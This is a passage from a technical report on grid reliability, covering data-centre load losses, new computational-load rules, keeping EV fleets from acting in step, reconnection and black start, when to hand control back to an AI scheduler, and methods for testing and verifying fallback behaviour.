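Repeated dips may have contributed too. According to Dominion's log, the line reconnected to the fault about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after it first opened, almost exactly as in 2024. Sites that count three dips in a minute would probably have transferred again, though the preliminary findings do not mention counting rules. The last two attempts also came 10 to 15 seconds before the second recorded loss. In January 2025, NERC had advised utilities to consider voltage-sensitive customers when they set reclosing schemes. Longer gaps or fewer attempts would reduce the number of dips, but brief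 faults would then cause longer interruptions.

The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 the rules allow. To lower the voltage, automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators connected two reactors. One power station near the data centres absorbed 266 megavars. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

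Published totals for the event differ because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4,069 MW | The two losses in Dominion's log, added together |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone between 07:56 and 07:57 |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across the whole of PJM between 07:55:40 and 07:56:45 |

The two falls in demand also include whatever other customers did at the time. The times don't match, possibly because the two companies' systems record changes with different delays. PJM's demand reached its low point 55 seconds before the time Dominion logged for the second loss. Other sources give lower figures. Owens, in an opinion piece, quotes PJM's early report of more than 3 GW, and Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first loss alone. PJM's rounded total of about 3,800 MW is the best single figure.

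PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) took a more serious view from within the data-centre industry. The grid frequency supports PJM's assessment, because the lost demand was small compared with the grid that covers most of eastern North America. But Dominion's zone lost 22% of its demand, and one group's fallback apparently triggered another's. The voltage limits at the sites that stayed connected determined whether a third group would have followed.

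### Why data centres leave early

Owners choose sensitive settings because computers and cooling equipment can fail when the supply voltage is poor. NERC says the batteries are meant to carry the site through a short disturbance or until a generator starts. An owner who sees three dips in a minute can reasonably expect a longer outage, and starting the generators early saves the battery for it. Waiting for staff to reconnect the site keeps it from returning to a line that is still faulty.

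The owner also risks more by transferring too late, which could stop thousands of computers, than by transferring too early, which burns some diesel. To the owner, a fallback that keeps the computers running has worked, regardless of its effect on the grid.

A less sensitive setting would not necessarily put the computers at much risk. No minute of the 2024 sequence contained more than four dips, so a site that disconnected only after five in a minute would have returned to the grid after each one. Its battery would have covered six brief interruptions, which should take little energy. The battery would have had slightly less charge if a real outage followed, and some UPS designs may not tolerate repeated transfers well. Still, PJM seems right that these sites disconnect too early when faults clear within a tenth of a second.

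PJM compares the problem to one with earlier wind and solar inverters, which also disconnected during minor disturbances. It introduced voluntary ride-through guidelines for those inverters in 2019.

### American rules for computational loads

US regulators use the term "computational load" for the demand of servers, storage and networking equipment, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines. A 2025 alert from NERC described several unexpected losses of 1,000 MW or more of this load, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Replies to the alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

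On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include collecting data centres' protection settings, studying how much load a fault could remove, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for leaving the actions undone. Communication alone would not be enough, because these losses happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

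The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, set binding deadlines for NERC on 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) orders NERC to file its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. According to Wharton, the first standards should cover connection requirements and the data engineers need for simulations. Minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027.

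A draft NERC white paper recommends basing those requirements on new Texas rules, according to Henry. The Texas rules specify which voltage and frequency disturbances a site must ride through and how it must return to normal consumption. The version that ERCOT proposed in November 2025 covered sites of at least 75 MW where computing or similar electronic equipment made up at least half of demand, according to conference slides published by NERC (2026).

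Meanwhile, PJM began work on its own rules. Its September draft, *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), covers loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above. An accompanying PJM presentation (2026) adds frequency limits and requirements for restoring demand after a fault. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, warns that demand that stays low after a fault can lead to overloaded lines, further outages or even voltage collapse.

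NERC's first standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. At the start of December 2026, data centres still had no national ride-through standard.

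NERC's proposed standards have the same size thresholds as PJM's draft, so fifty separate data centres of 40 MW each could drop 2 GW together without any of them being covered. The 100,000 cars in the example would also fall outside the rules, even though their 1.4 GW swing is nearly as large as the Virginia loss of 2024. A size threshold for each site is easy to enforce, but the danger depends on how much capacity responds to the same trigger.

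### Keeping devices out of step

Designers can spread out a fleet's response or reduce the number of devices that respond to one failure. The table shows five remedies, each applied separately to the 100,000 cars.

| Remedy | Effect on the fleet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | Demand rises by about 140 MW a minute | Some cars discharge for 10 minutes longer and lose up to 1.2 kWh |
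| Ten different thresholds | Ten jumps of 140 MW | The same owners always respond first |
| Ramp over 10 minutes | Demand rises by 140 MW a minute | Every car responds slowly |
| No vendor controls more than 20% of the cars | One vendor's failure moves at most 280 MW | Vendors lose economies of scale, and someone must track their shares |
| Different fallbacks: a third of the cars hold, a third stop and a third charge at 2 kW | A jump of about 530 MW | Engineers must test three fallbacks, and some owners get a less useful one |

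Random delay is the simplest remedy because it works without communication. If each car picks a delay at random between zero and 10 minutes, about 167 cars switch each second. In so large a fleet, chance typically changes the number switching in any one minute by only about 1%. Britain's smart charging rules already require a random delay, by default up to 10 minutes, when a charge point starts charging or changes its rate.

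The delays have to differ between chargers. Simple software often generates "random" numbers from a starting value, and identical chargers that restart together may use the same one and therefore all choose the same delay. Including each charger's serial number in the starting value prevents this, and adding the date keeps the same owners from always waiting longest.

Different thresholds work well for responses to frequency or voltage, because each device can act as soon as it detects its own limit. In a severe disturbance, however, the frequency or voltage may cross all the limits almost at once. A frequency rising at 0.625 Hz per second passes all the German switch-off points between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz in about two seconds. A slope like the one for newer inverters is usually better, because each device then contributes a little throughout.

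A ramp is also smooth in principle, but much alternating-current charging equipment cannot run below about 1.4 kW. If the same limit applies to discharging, each car must jump from 1.4 kW of discharge to zero and later from zero to 1.4 kW of charging. Unless the cars start their ramps at different times, the fleet's power jumps by 140 MW twice. Adding a random delay to each car's ramp solves this, but the last cars take longer to reach their default.

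Limits on vendors reduce the damage from a bad update or a failed server, while delays and ramps only spread that damage out. The limits are hard to define because five brands may use the same cloud service, and many chargers may contain the same communication module. A regulator would have to count capacity by shared component as well as by brand. Vendors can get some of the benefit by sending an update to 1% of devices first and waiting before sending it to the rest, but the wait leaves the other devices exposed for longer if the update fixes a security flaw.

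Using different fallback logic helps against faults in the logic itself, but the example fleet would still jump by more than 500 MW if every car switched at the same moment. The cars therefore need to switch at different times too. These differences also make the fleet harder to predict, so the grid operator should know how much capacity follows each fallback.

Designers should delay only the changes that can safely wait, such as moving to a default after losing a schedule. A car feeding an unintentional island has to stop within two seconds, and a battery that waits several minutes to respond to a falling frequency is useless as fast reserve. A car that is charging when the frequency falls should stop or reduce its charging at once, then resume gradually after the frequency recovers. A car due to start charging should wait while the frequency is low, unless waiting would make it miss its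 owner's deadline.

An aggregator's AI scheduler can also limit the problem before anything fails. For each schedule it proposes, it can calculate the largest change in power that one shared failure could cause. If the grid can withstand a sudden loss of 1 GW and each car's fallback changes its power by 14 kW, no more than about 71,000 cars with that fallback should discharge under one server. If the fallback is to stop discharging and wait, each car changes by only 7 kW, and the limit rises to about 143,000. The grid operator should set the 1 GW limit and allow for other fleets that depend on the same cloud service, because one aggregator's scheduler has no data on those fleets.

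## Rejoining the grid and returning control to the AI

A fleet that has fallen back without harm can still cause a disturbance when it returns. Its equipment has to reconnect to a live grid without a jolt, and relays can check this by measurement. Someone also has to decide when to trust a communication link, a data source or an AI controller again, and there may be no measurement that can settle this. Reconnecting to the grid and returning control to the AI can happen at different times. For example, a microgrid can rejoin the grid under its local controller a week before the AI regains control.

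### Closing the switch

Before an island rejoins the grid, the two voltages have to match in size, frequency and phase (the point each wave has reached in its cycle). If they are equal in size but differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open switch is

V_switch = 2·V·sin(δ/2)

The voltage across the open switch depends on the phase angle between the island and the grid. It is 17% of normal voltage at 10°, 100% at 60° and 200% at 180°. When the switch closes, this voltage drives a current limited only by the impedance of the generator and the network. If normal voltage would drive five times the generator's rated current through that impedance, closing at 10° produces about 0.9 times rated current, and closing at 180° produces ten times. A current as large as the latter can crack the generator's shaft. An inverter would probably trip, and the island might lose the source that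 was holding its voltage.

IEEE 1547-2018 sets these limits for DERs that produce their own voltage before they connect:

| Total DER rating | Frequency difference | Voltage difference | Phase difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kVA | 0.3 Hz | 10% | 20° |
| 500 to 1,500 kVA | 0.2 Hz | 5% | 15° |
| Above 1,500 kVA | 0.1 Hz | 3% | 10° |

A frequency difference of Δf hertz between the island and the grid makes their phase difference drift by 360·Δf degrees per second. At 0.1 Hz the drift is 36° a second, so the phase difference stays within 10° of zero for just over half a second. A breaker that takes 0.08 seconds to close needs its command about 3° before the phases align. If the frequencies are exactly equal, the phase difference is constant and may be too large to close the breaker, so the controller has to adjust the island's frequency slightly.

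*Implementing a Microgrid Protection and Control System* (Gibson, Diedesch and colleagues) describes a controller that reconnects a university campus in Spokane, Washington, to the grid. It shifts the frequency of the main battery and allows for phase drift when it closes the breaker. In a test on a real-time simulator, the frequency rose briefly to 60.087 Hz after closing. An AI could sensibly choose the hour for reconnection, but if the two frequencies differed by 0.1 Hz, a cloud command that arrived half a second late would close the breaker 18° off the intended angle. A relay at the switch should time the closing and block any command that arrives at the wrong angle.

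### Waiting, and the surge of demand

A grid that has just recovered may fail again within minutes. By default, IEEE 1547-2018 therefore requires a DER to wait until voltage has stayed between 91.7% and 105% of nominal, and frequency between 59.5 and 60.1 Hz, for five minutes. The DER then raises its output gradually over another five minutes. Sites below 500 kVA may instead return at full power after an extra random delay of up to five minutes, which keeps a fleet of home batteries from returning all at once.

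When power is restored, demand returns faster than generation. A feeder with 10 MW of demand and 8 MW of solar output draws 2 MW from the grid before a midday outage, but 10 MW for at least five minutes after it, while the solar is still off. Demand may also be higher than before the outage. Heaters and fridges normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all run together, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. A thousand homes with 3 kW heaters that each run a third of the time usually draw 1 MW, but could draw 3 MW when supply returns.

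Operators limit the surge by reconnecting customers in blocks. *Resilience of the Electric Grid through Trustable IoT-Coordinated Assets (Extended version)* (2024) found in simulation that restoring loads one after another avoided low voltage. The Spokane controller disconnects loads before it restarts the campus because the surge could trip the battery. It then reconnects the critical loads step by step.

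The waiting time in IEEE 1547-2018 does not cover cars that only charge, because the standard does not count controllable loads as DERs. Their chargers need their own delay, such as the random delay Britain requires, or every car on the street may start charging as the heaters come on.

### When to trust a link, a data source or an AI again

| Method of return | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
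| Automatic | Short link failures | Control flips back and forth, or an intruder gets back in |
| Automatic after a waiting time | Unreliable links and disturbances outside the device | An intruder or a hidden fault can outlast the wait |
| Trial in which the AI proposes but does not act | An AI that has failed a check or had an update | Calm conditions during the trial do not test it for an emergency |
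| By a person only | Intrusion, altered software, unexplained failures | Too few people, or approval without a real check |

Suppose a link works for eight minutes, fails for two and repeats this all day. If the AI regains control after one good minute, control changes hands in both directions 144 times a day. If it has to wait for ten good minutes, it never regains control. A designer could start with a short wait, double it after each failed return and call a person after the fifth. (The margin in the Simplex switching rule also prevents rapid flipping, but it tests the state of the grid and not the source of the commands.)

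A waiting time works for a communications link because the device can measure whether messages are getting through in both directions. For a doubtful sensor, the operator can compare its readings with an independent meter while the power changes. But no device can measure whether an intruder has left. At the smaller Polish heat plant in 2025, staff were reloading controllers while the intruder was still active in the network. After an intrusion, a person should therefore confirm that the software is clean and the keys have been replaced before the controller accepts remote commands again.

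During a trial period, the local controller runs the battery while the AI's proposals are only logged. If the AI makes n safe proposals in a row, its rate of unsafe proposals is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive safe proposals, or about ten days at one every five minutes. This calculation assumes that the proposals are independent and that later conditions resemble those of the trial. The trial also misses harm that builds up over many proposals, because none of them are carried out. For example, a scheduler that would slowly empty the battery looks harmless if the local controller keeps refilling it. Engineers should therefore also simulate the results of carrying out the proposals.

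Human approval becomes impractical if a person must examine each device. At five minutes each, 100,000 batteries would take more than 8,000 hours. One person could approve the whole fleet at once, but then one mistake would affect every battery. A compromise is to approve a group of batteries with the same software and cause of failure, and to restore AI control to 1% of the group first.

The site must also be ready before the AI regains control. If the grid had returned to the hospital in the earlier example at 03:30, the battery would have held 0.96 MWh. During the five-minute supply check, that would have fallen to about 0.89 MWh, well below the 1.64 MWh floor for AI dispatch. Charging to the floor at 0.5 MW with 10% losses would have taken another 100 minutes, so even a sound AI should not have regained control before about 05:15.

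### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

A rule that requires human intervention can turn a brief disturbance into hours of disruption. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire and several generators disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, the frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes and all customers had power within 45 minutes.

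The railway took much longer. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) counts 29 Siemens-built trains that shut down within 0.2 seconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The overhead lines were still live, and most other trains kept running. Drivers restarted seven of the 29 with a battery reset. The other 22 needed a technician with a laptop, and the operator at first had only 18 to send. (The rail regulator's conclusion gives 30 instead of 22, but its account of the event and Ofgem's report agree on 22.)

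The stranded trains trapped two others. In total, 371 services were cancelled and another 220 were partly cancelled. The rail regulator reports that full service resumed within 24 hours, but the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) describes major delays into Sunday, two days after the power cut.

The seven trains and the 22 ran different versions of the software. Under version 3.25, a driver could clear the shutdown. Siemens had realised that a driver who did not know the cause might use the same reset after a serious electrical fault and re-energise damaged equipment, risking fire or electrocution. In version 3.27, Siemens therefore made some shutdowns, including those triggered by low supply frequency, last until a technician had examined the train.

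That reasoning was sound for a damaged converter, which stays dangerous after it stops, but not for low frequency. The rail regulator understood that the low-frequency shutdown was meant to prevent electrical interference with signalling, a danger that ends when the frequency recovers. The original design had the converters stop below 49 Hz and restart by themselves above 49.5 Hz, which would have restored traction within about five minutes. Siemens accepted that a temporary dip should not have caused a permanent lock-out, and Ofgem concluded that an automatic reset would have avoided the disruption to these trains.

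Siemens had also chosen a remedy that relied on failures being rare and happening one at a time. A damaged converter usually strands one train, but a frequency dip affects every train with the same software at once. For the same reason, a home battery should wait for a technician after a cell overheats, but restart by itself, with a delay, after a frequency dip.

Reconnecting too early was also a risk that evening. Two local network companies reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. Their owner agreed to pay £1.5 million.

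### Starting a dead grid

After a total blackout there is no live grid to rejoin. Large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. An engineer quoted in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) said any generator above 30 or 40 MW needs a smaller one to start it. Black start means restoring the grid from sources that need no outside supply, such as diesel generators, some hydroelectric plants, or batteries with grid-forming inverters.

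Operators use the first source to energise a line to a larger station, start that station and continue to the next, along a route called a crank path. At each step they connect some customers, because generators need a minimum load and an empty high-voltage line raises the voltage. These additions have to be small because, with 5% droop, connecting customers who draw a tenth of the island's generating capacity lowers the frequency by 0.25 Hz, and cold load pickup could double that drop.

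Several islands can grow at once and then synchronise. *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based SmartGrid* (2023), a survey, describes research on "bottom-up" black start from DERs, which could be faster and more flexible than waiting for large power stations. It could fail badly if an AI scheduler treated the return of voltage as the end of the emergency and resumed normal charging on an island of a few megawatts. IEEE 1547-2018 requires DERs to have a "permit service" setting that the operator can switch off to keep them from returning to service. Chargers need a similar setting, with a long stored delay that applies when the operator cannot reach them.

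### Black start without trusted data: Plum Island

Black start depends on communication networks, which themselves need power. *Talking After Lights Out* (Janak, Chee and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. A cyberattack makes it worse because the links that survive may carry false readings. The Chilean operator struggled in 2025 merely because it had no data on three breakers.

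The US defence research agency DARPA studied this problem in its RADICS programme, which held seven exercises, mostly on Plum Island, New York. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) gives the example of a display that shows a substation as live when it is dead, so nobody tries to restore it.

In the November 2018 exercise, more than 100 people worked on a small live grid that had been down for a month in the scenario. Two mock utilities had to supply one critical building while an attacking team interfered. One utility began by sending workers to operate switches by hand because it assumed its computers were compromised. Sobczak notes that Ukrainian companies had restored power the same way within hours after a real attack in 2015.

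The researchers' monitoring tools relied on physical tests instead of the grid's digital signals, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). Even so, the team lost a whole day to a suspected attack that was actually an ordinary anomaly. Operators also waited an hour or two at a time for specialists to arrive by ferry, and in a real emergency they might wait days. The British railway had a similar shortage of technicians, but the grid specialists are scarcer.

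T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) explains that repaired equipment could be infected again as soon as it reconnected to something still infected, so the teams checked each step before taking the next. When a breaker received a command, one tool checked for voltage on the far side to see whether the breaker had moved. If nobody had authorised the command, a technician could switch the breaker to local mode, in which most breakers ignore remote commands. The chief scientist at the organisation that developed the tool wrote the article, so the tool's good results need independent confirmation.

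Janak and colleagues built a separate emergency network from portable units, which devices could join only after inspection. On the electrical side, *SUGAR-R* (2019) describes software that lets an engineer check, without the usual control network, whether the grid will stay stable after the next switching step. DARPA reports that the underlying method cuts the time to build a grid model from days to minutes or less on an ordinary laptop.

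The 2018 teams restored power to the building by the seventh day, but this is weak evidence that the tools would work in a real attack, because the organisers adjusted the difficulty to keep the outcome close. The last exercise, in October 2020, gave better evidence because staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves. The US Department of Energy has since continued the exercises, and *Powering Resilience* (2025) reports more than 250 participants that year.

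An AI dispatcher would be among the last systems to return after such an attack, since it needs data from many devices and each has to pass inspection first. Inspection is still difficult. DARPA found that responders had no good way to examine an infected grid device or tell what it was doing. A neural network's stored weights are easier to check for tampering, because a computer can compare them with a trusted copy in seconds. But if the network made the bad decisions on its own, reloading the trusted copy brings the fault back.

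## How fallback behaviour is tested and proved

Reloading a trusted copy of a controller helps only if that trust was based on good evidence. Evidence about a fallback is hard to collect because the fallback rarely runs and nobody wants to create the conditions that trigger it. Engineers therefore combine methods, ranging from proofs that cover every case in a simplified model to live drills that test one case on the real grid.

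| Method | What a pass shows | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a model | Nothing in the stated range breaks the requirement | The equations and the range are right | Anything outside the model, such as a wrongly wired sensor |
| Automated search in simulation | A determined search found no failure | The simulator behaves like the site | Failures the search did not reach |
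| Real controller on a simulated grid | The actual hardware and software respond correctly and in time | The simulated equipment behaves like the real equipment | Undocumented behaviour of inverters and relays |
| Certification of a single device | A sample of the product meets the standard | Other units are the same | Interactions between devices, and later changes |
| Site test | The installed equipment worked that day | Nothing important has changed since | Conditions too dangerous to create |
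| Live drill | Equipment and staff got through a whole outage | A real emergency would be similar | Rare combinations of failures |

### Proof over a model

The barrier certificates and temporal-logic requirements described earlier are both suited to proof. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) applies the approach to voltage control under attack. In its model, each customer's droop controller adjusts reactive power, and an attacker can corrupt both the sensors and the reactive power that the inverter delivers. The paper derives conditions that keep the controllers within a safe region under any attack within an assumed limit. The proof also covers limits on inverter loading and customer voltage, because a corrupted output could exceed these even while the controllers stay in their safe region. The example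 network has five customers, far fewer than a typical feeder.

Network size is a common obstacle to formal proof because the computation grows sharply with size. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) therefore uses formal proof for small networks and sampling for medium-sized ones. It argues that success with both methods makes validity for the medium-sized networks "almost assured", which is weaker than a proof.

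Proofs about a grid with an active safety controller are also scarce. *Power System CBFs* (2026) reviews studies that calculate every path a grid model could take after a disturbance. All of them covered grids with no control or only passive control, and none included a filter that corrects unsafe commands in real time. Other fields are further ahead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, reports that researchers have verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car.

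### Verifying a neural network

Neural-network verification looks for the worst output over a whole range of inputs, rather than over a sample. If c is a quantity with an upper limit c_max, the worst violation is

ν = max over all x in X of max(c(x) − c_max, 0)

where X is the range of inputs. The verifier encloses each artificial neuron's response between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network to get a ceiling on c. If the ceiling is above the limit, the verifier splits the range into smaller parts and tries again. It stops when it has a proof, a real counterexample or no time left. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply a leading tool of this kind to the stability and safety of controllers.

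*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tool to neural networks that estimate the cheapest generator outputs within the grid's limits. On the largest test grid, which had 793 buses (connection points), a neural network that predicts the voltage at every bus was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. The table shows the neural network's worst violations in per-unit values. One unit of power is normally 100 MW on such test grids, and one unit of voltage is the nominal voltage.

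| | Ordinary training | Training that penalises the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Worst generator violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proven ceiling on generator violations | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Proven ceiling on voltage violations | 53 | 0.35 |

The ceiling of 3,820 units equals 382 GW, about 29 times the grid's demand. It is that high because the bounds are loose, so it is a poor guide to how the network really behaves. After the special training, the worst generator violation must lie between 0.76 and 4.66 units, or 76 and 466 MW. A simple limiter can cut an excessive generator set-point back to its limit, but no such limiter exists for a line flow or the voltage at a distant bus. Giraud and colleagues accept that the voltage ceiling may still be too high for widespread use. They proved that the specially trained network never overloads a line on a 57-bus grid.

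These results cover only steady operation with demand between 60% and 100% of nominal, not the seconds after a generator trips. For networks that predict generator set-points directly, the ceilings fell almost to zero as the researchers shrank the input range towards a single point. A designer could verify a narrow range and switch to the fallback outside it, but the fallback would then take over more often.

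*ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) found that more training data can make predictions more accurate without reducing constraint violations by as much. The models it tested had largely learned statistical patterns rather than the physics of power flow, so the paper recommends stress-testing models under heavy load before anyone relies on them.

Some guarantees cover only part of the task. In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) estimate the state of a grid after a line fails by applying a neural network repeatedly. They derived conditions that guarantee the calculation will converge on an answer, and these conditions held for every outage they tested on a 118-bus grid. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the answers, for which their evidence comes from numerical tests.

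A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) checks a learned screening tool against full power-flow calculations while the tool runs, which keeps the rate of violations below a chosen level even when conditions change. This kind of guarantee suits a tool that screens thousands of cases, but it is less suitable for a hospital that separates from the grid once a year and needs that separation to work.

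The October 2026 agenda advises engineers to verify the parts whose correct behaviour they can state exactly, such as interfaces, monitors and safety limits, rather than an entire large model. Its examples are mostly vehicles and drones, but the advice fits grid controllers well. In a battery, the rule that enforces the minimum charge is far easier to verify than the AI scheduler.

### Searching for failures in simulation

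An automated search runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to breaking a requirement, and changes the conditions to bring the next run closer. In the earlier hospital example, a search that varied the load, the delay and the meter error would soon find that a 1% error in the battery's charge reading can break the reserve requirement, even when the controller follows its program.

A search that finds no dangerous inputs is weaker evidence. In the microgrid experiment described earlier, Damare and colleagues started from 100,000 states and found eight dangerous inputs for one configuration. At the same success rate, a search from 1,000 states would have had about a 92% chance of finding none.

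*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends testing near known limits and around the change from normal to degraded operation. Counting how many artificial neurons the tests activate is a poor substitute, because tests that activate more neurons do not necessarily reveal more faults. Tests can also help set a switching threshold that no formula supplies, such as how much several predictions may disagree before the fallback takes over. According to the paper, such a threshold remains an empirical estimate, even if the rest of the switching rule has a proof.

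A search can only find failures that the simulator can produce. If a turbine model leaves out the limit on repeated voltage dips that contributed to South Australia's blackout, simulating more storms will not reveal the failures it causes.

### Real controllers on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The controller receives the signals it would receive on site, and its commands change the simulation. The test can expose slow responses and programming errors without putting customers at risk.

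IEEE 2030.8, a standard from 2018, sets out tests for the dispatch and transition functions of microgrid controllers. The tester fixes the starting conditions, such as the imported power and the battery's charge, then triggers an event, such as an unplanned separation, and compares the measured response with that microgrid's requirements. A controller that passes at one site may therefore fail at another with less storage or larger motors.

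Banshee, a fictional microgrid designed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is a well-known test case. It has three areas, each with its own grid connection. *Robust Microgrid Control System for Seamless Transition* (Manson, Nayak and Allen, 2017) describes a test of a controller built to respond in less than 16 milliseconds. The test opened all three grid connections at once, which created three islands.

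| Area | Sources | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 MVA diesel generator | Shed three loads |
| 2 | 3 MVA battery and 5 MVA of solar panels | Shed no load and made the battery set voltage and frequency |
| 3 | 3.5 MVA combined heat and power plant | Shed two loads and restored them later |

All three islands survived, and the researchers found that no protection threshold had been crossed. The researchers work for the controller's vendor, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, and built the simulation themselves. The result for Area 2 depends heavily on the simulated battery. The paper warns that inverters with undisclosed controls often trip "at the first sign of trouble" and that the battery might not survive separation alone. If the battery tripped, the controller would have to connect Area 2 to a neighbouring area, restart the battery and solar panels, and restore the loads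 30 seconds apart.

### Certifying a single device

IEEE 1547.1-2020 contains the tests for IEEE 1547, including the balanced generation-to-load test for unintentional islands. It recreates an island whose load exactly matches its generation:

1. The tester connects the inverter to a real or simulated grid and to a load made of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor.
2. The tester adjusts the resistor to absorb all the inverter's active power, and the inductor and capacitor to resonate at 60 Hz.
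3. The tester opens the switch to the grid.
4. The inverter passes if it stops energising the load and trips within two seconds.

For a 5 kW inverter and a quality factor of 1, the resistor absorbs 5 kW, and the inductor and capacitor each exchange 5 kilovars. Even if their reactive powers differ by 5%, the frequency stays within the default trip limits, so the inverter cannot pass the test by relying on those limits alone.

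Gonzalez, Kern and Ropp describe a draft of the procedure in *Loss of Utility Detection Capabilities for Today's Utility Interconnected Photovoltaic Inverters*. The tester varies the reactive balance from −5% to +5% in steps of 1% and repeats the three longest runs, which makes 14 tests. Repeating these at two power levels, with five combinations of grid-support functions at each, brings the total to 140. A shorter version needs about 60 tests. The tester first switches off the inverter's island detection and confirms that the island lasts more than two seconds, then repeats the test with detection on.

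The run without detection matters because a badly tuned load would make the island collapse by itself, and the inverter would pass the test without detecting anything. Engineers testing other fallbacks should likewise show that the failure happens without the fallback before crediting it with preventing the failure.

The standard's test covers one inverter at a time, but a street may have dozens. If one manufacturer's inverters push the frequency up to detect an island and another's push it down, the two pushes can partly cancel out. Inverters that disturb the grid at different times can also weaken each other's effect.

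The reassuring laboratory results mentioned earlier came from only three inverter products. According to Narang and colleagues, the longest island lasted 711 milliseconds in 150 tests of the inverters running separately, and 632 milliseconds in 244 tests with inverters running together. Islands lasted longer in simulations, which suggests that other combinations of inverters could do worse, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

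Certification covers products of the same design as the tested sample. If a manufacturer later sends out a new neural network that affects island detection, the original test result may no longer apply. Island detection is therefore best kept in separate software that AI updates cannot change.

### Site tests and live drills

A site test can reveal a reversed sensor, a jammed breaker or a load on the wrong circuit. To test unplanned islanding, engineers open the grid breaker without alerting the controller. At the hospital, they could begin at night with almost no power flowing through the breaker, then repeat the test with larger imports if it goes well. In a further test, they would block the diesel generator from starting and check that the ordinary loads disconnect when the battery reaches its limit. Staff would need a second source of power ready for the critical loads throughout.

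A failed test could cut off real customers, so developers often test separation from the grid in simulation first. GE Grid Solutions' *GE/Alstom Grid's Microgrid RD&D and Testing of PIDC and PWD Systems* (2021), on two microgrids at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, lists unplanned islanding among its simulations. The live tests it lists cover measurements, alarms and control of equipment, but they do not show that a site would keep running if it lost the grid.

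The US Army went much further in April 2019, when it cut the power to Fort Bragg in North Carolina for about 12 hours without warning. The exercise tested how the base would cope with a cyberattack on its power supply, and the base apologised to residents afterwards. An unannounced drill shows what people do when they have not prepared, but it can endanger them. A hospital should warn its clinical staff but could keep the exact time from the engineers on duty.

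Drills need repeating because backup equipment can fail while idle. If hidden faults appear at a rate λ and each test finds and repairs them, the share of time the equipment is unavailable is roughly

U = λ·T / 2

where T is the time between tests. With one hidden fault every ten years on average, yearly tests leave a generator unavailable about 5% of the time, and monthly tests about 0.4%. Frequent starts cause some wear, but for a hospital the gain is clearly worth it.

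NERC's standards and the EU's emergency and restoration code require tests of black-start units at least every three years. At the same fault rate, a unit tested every three years would be unavailable roughly 15% of the time. More frequent tests would help, especially if they included energising a dead line and picking up load. Some tests should also take place with the AI, the cloud service and the normal communication links switched off.

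### When the installed settings are wrong

A proof or laboratory test applies to a design, but the equipment installed on the grid may not follow that design. Investigators in Spain and Chile found protection equipment whose settings or behaviour did not meet the requirements.

Small error rates add up. If a site has 40 safety settings and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such sites would have at least one wrong setting, even if the design were flawless.

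A configuration audit compares a device's actual configuration with the one engineers approved. The auditor should read the settings from the device itself, because the owner's database may contain the same mistake as the paperwork. For a neural network, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can show whether the stored weights match the approved version. A technician can also feed a known voltage into a relay and time its response, which tests the wiring as well as the stored setting.

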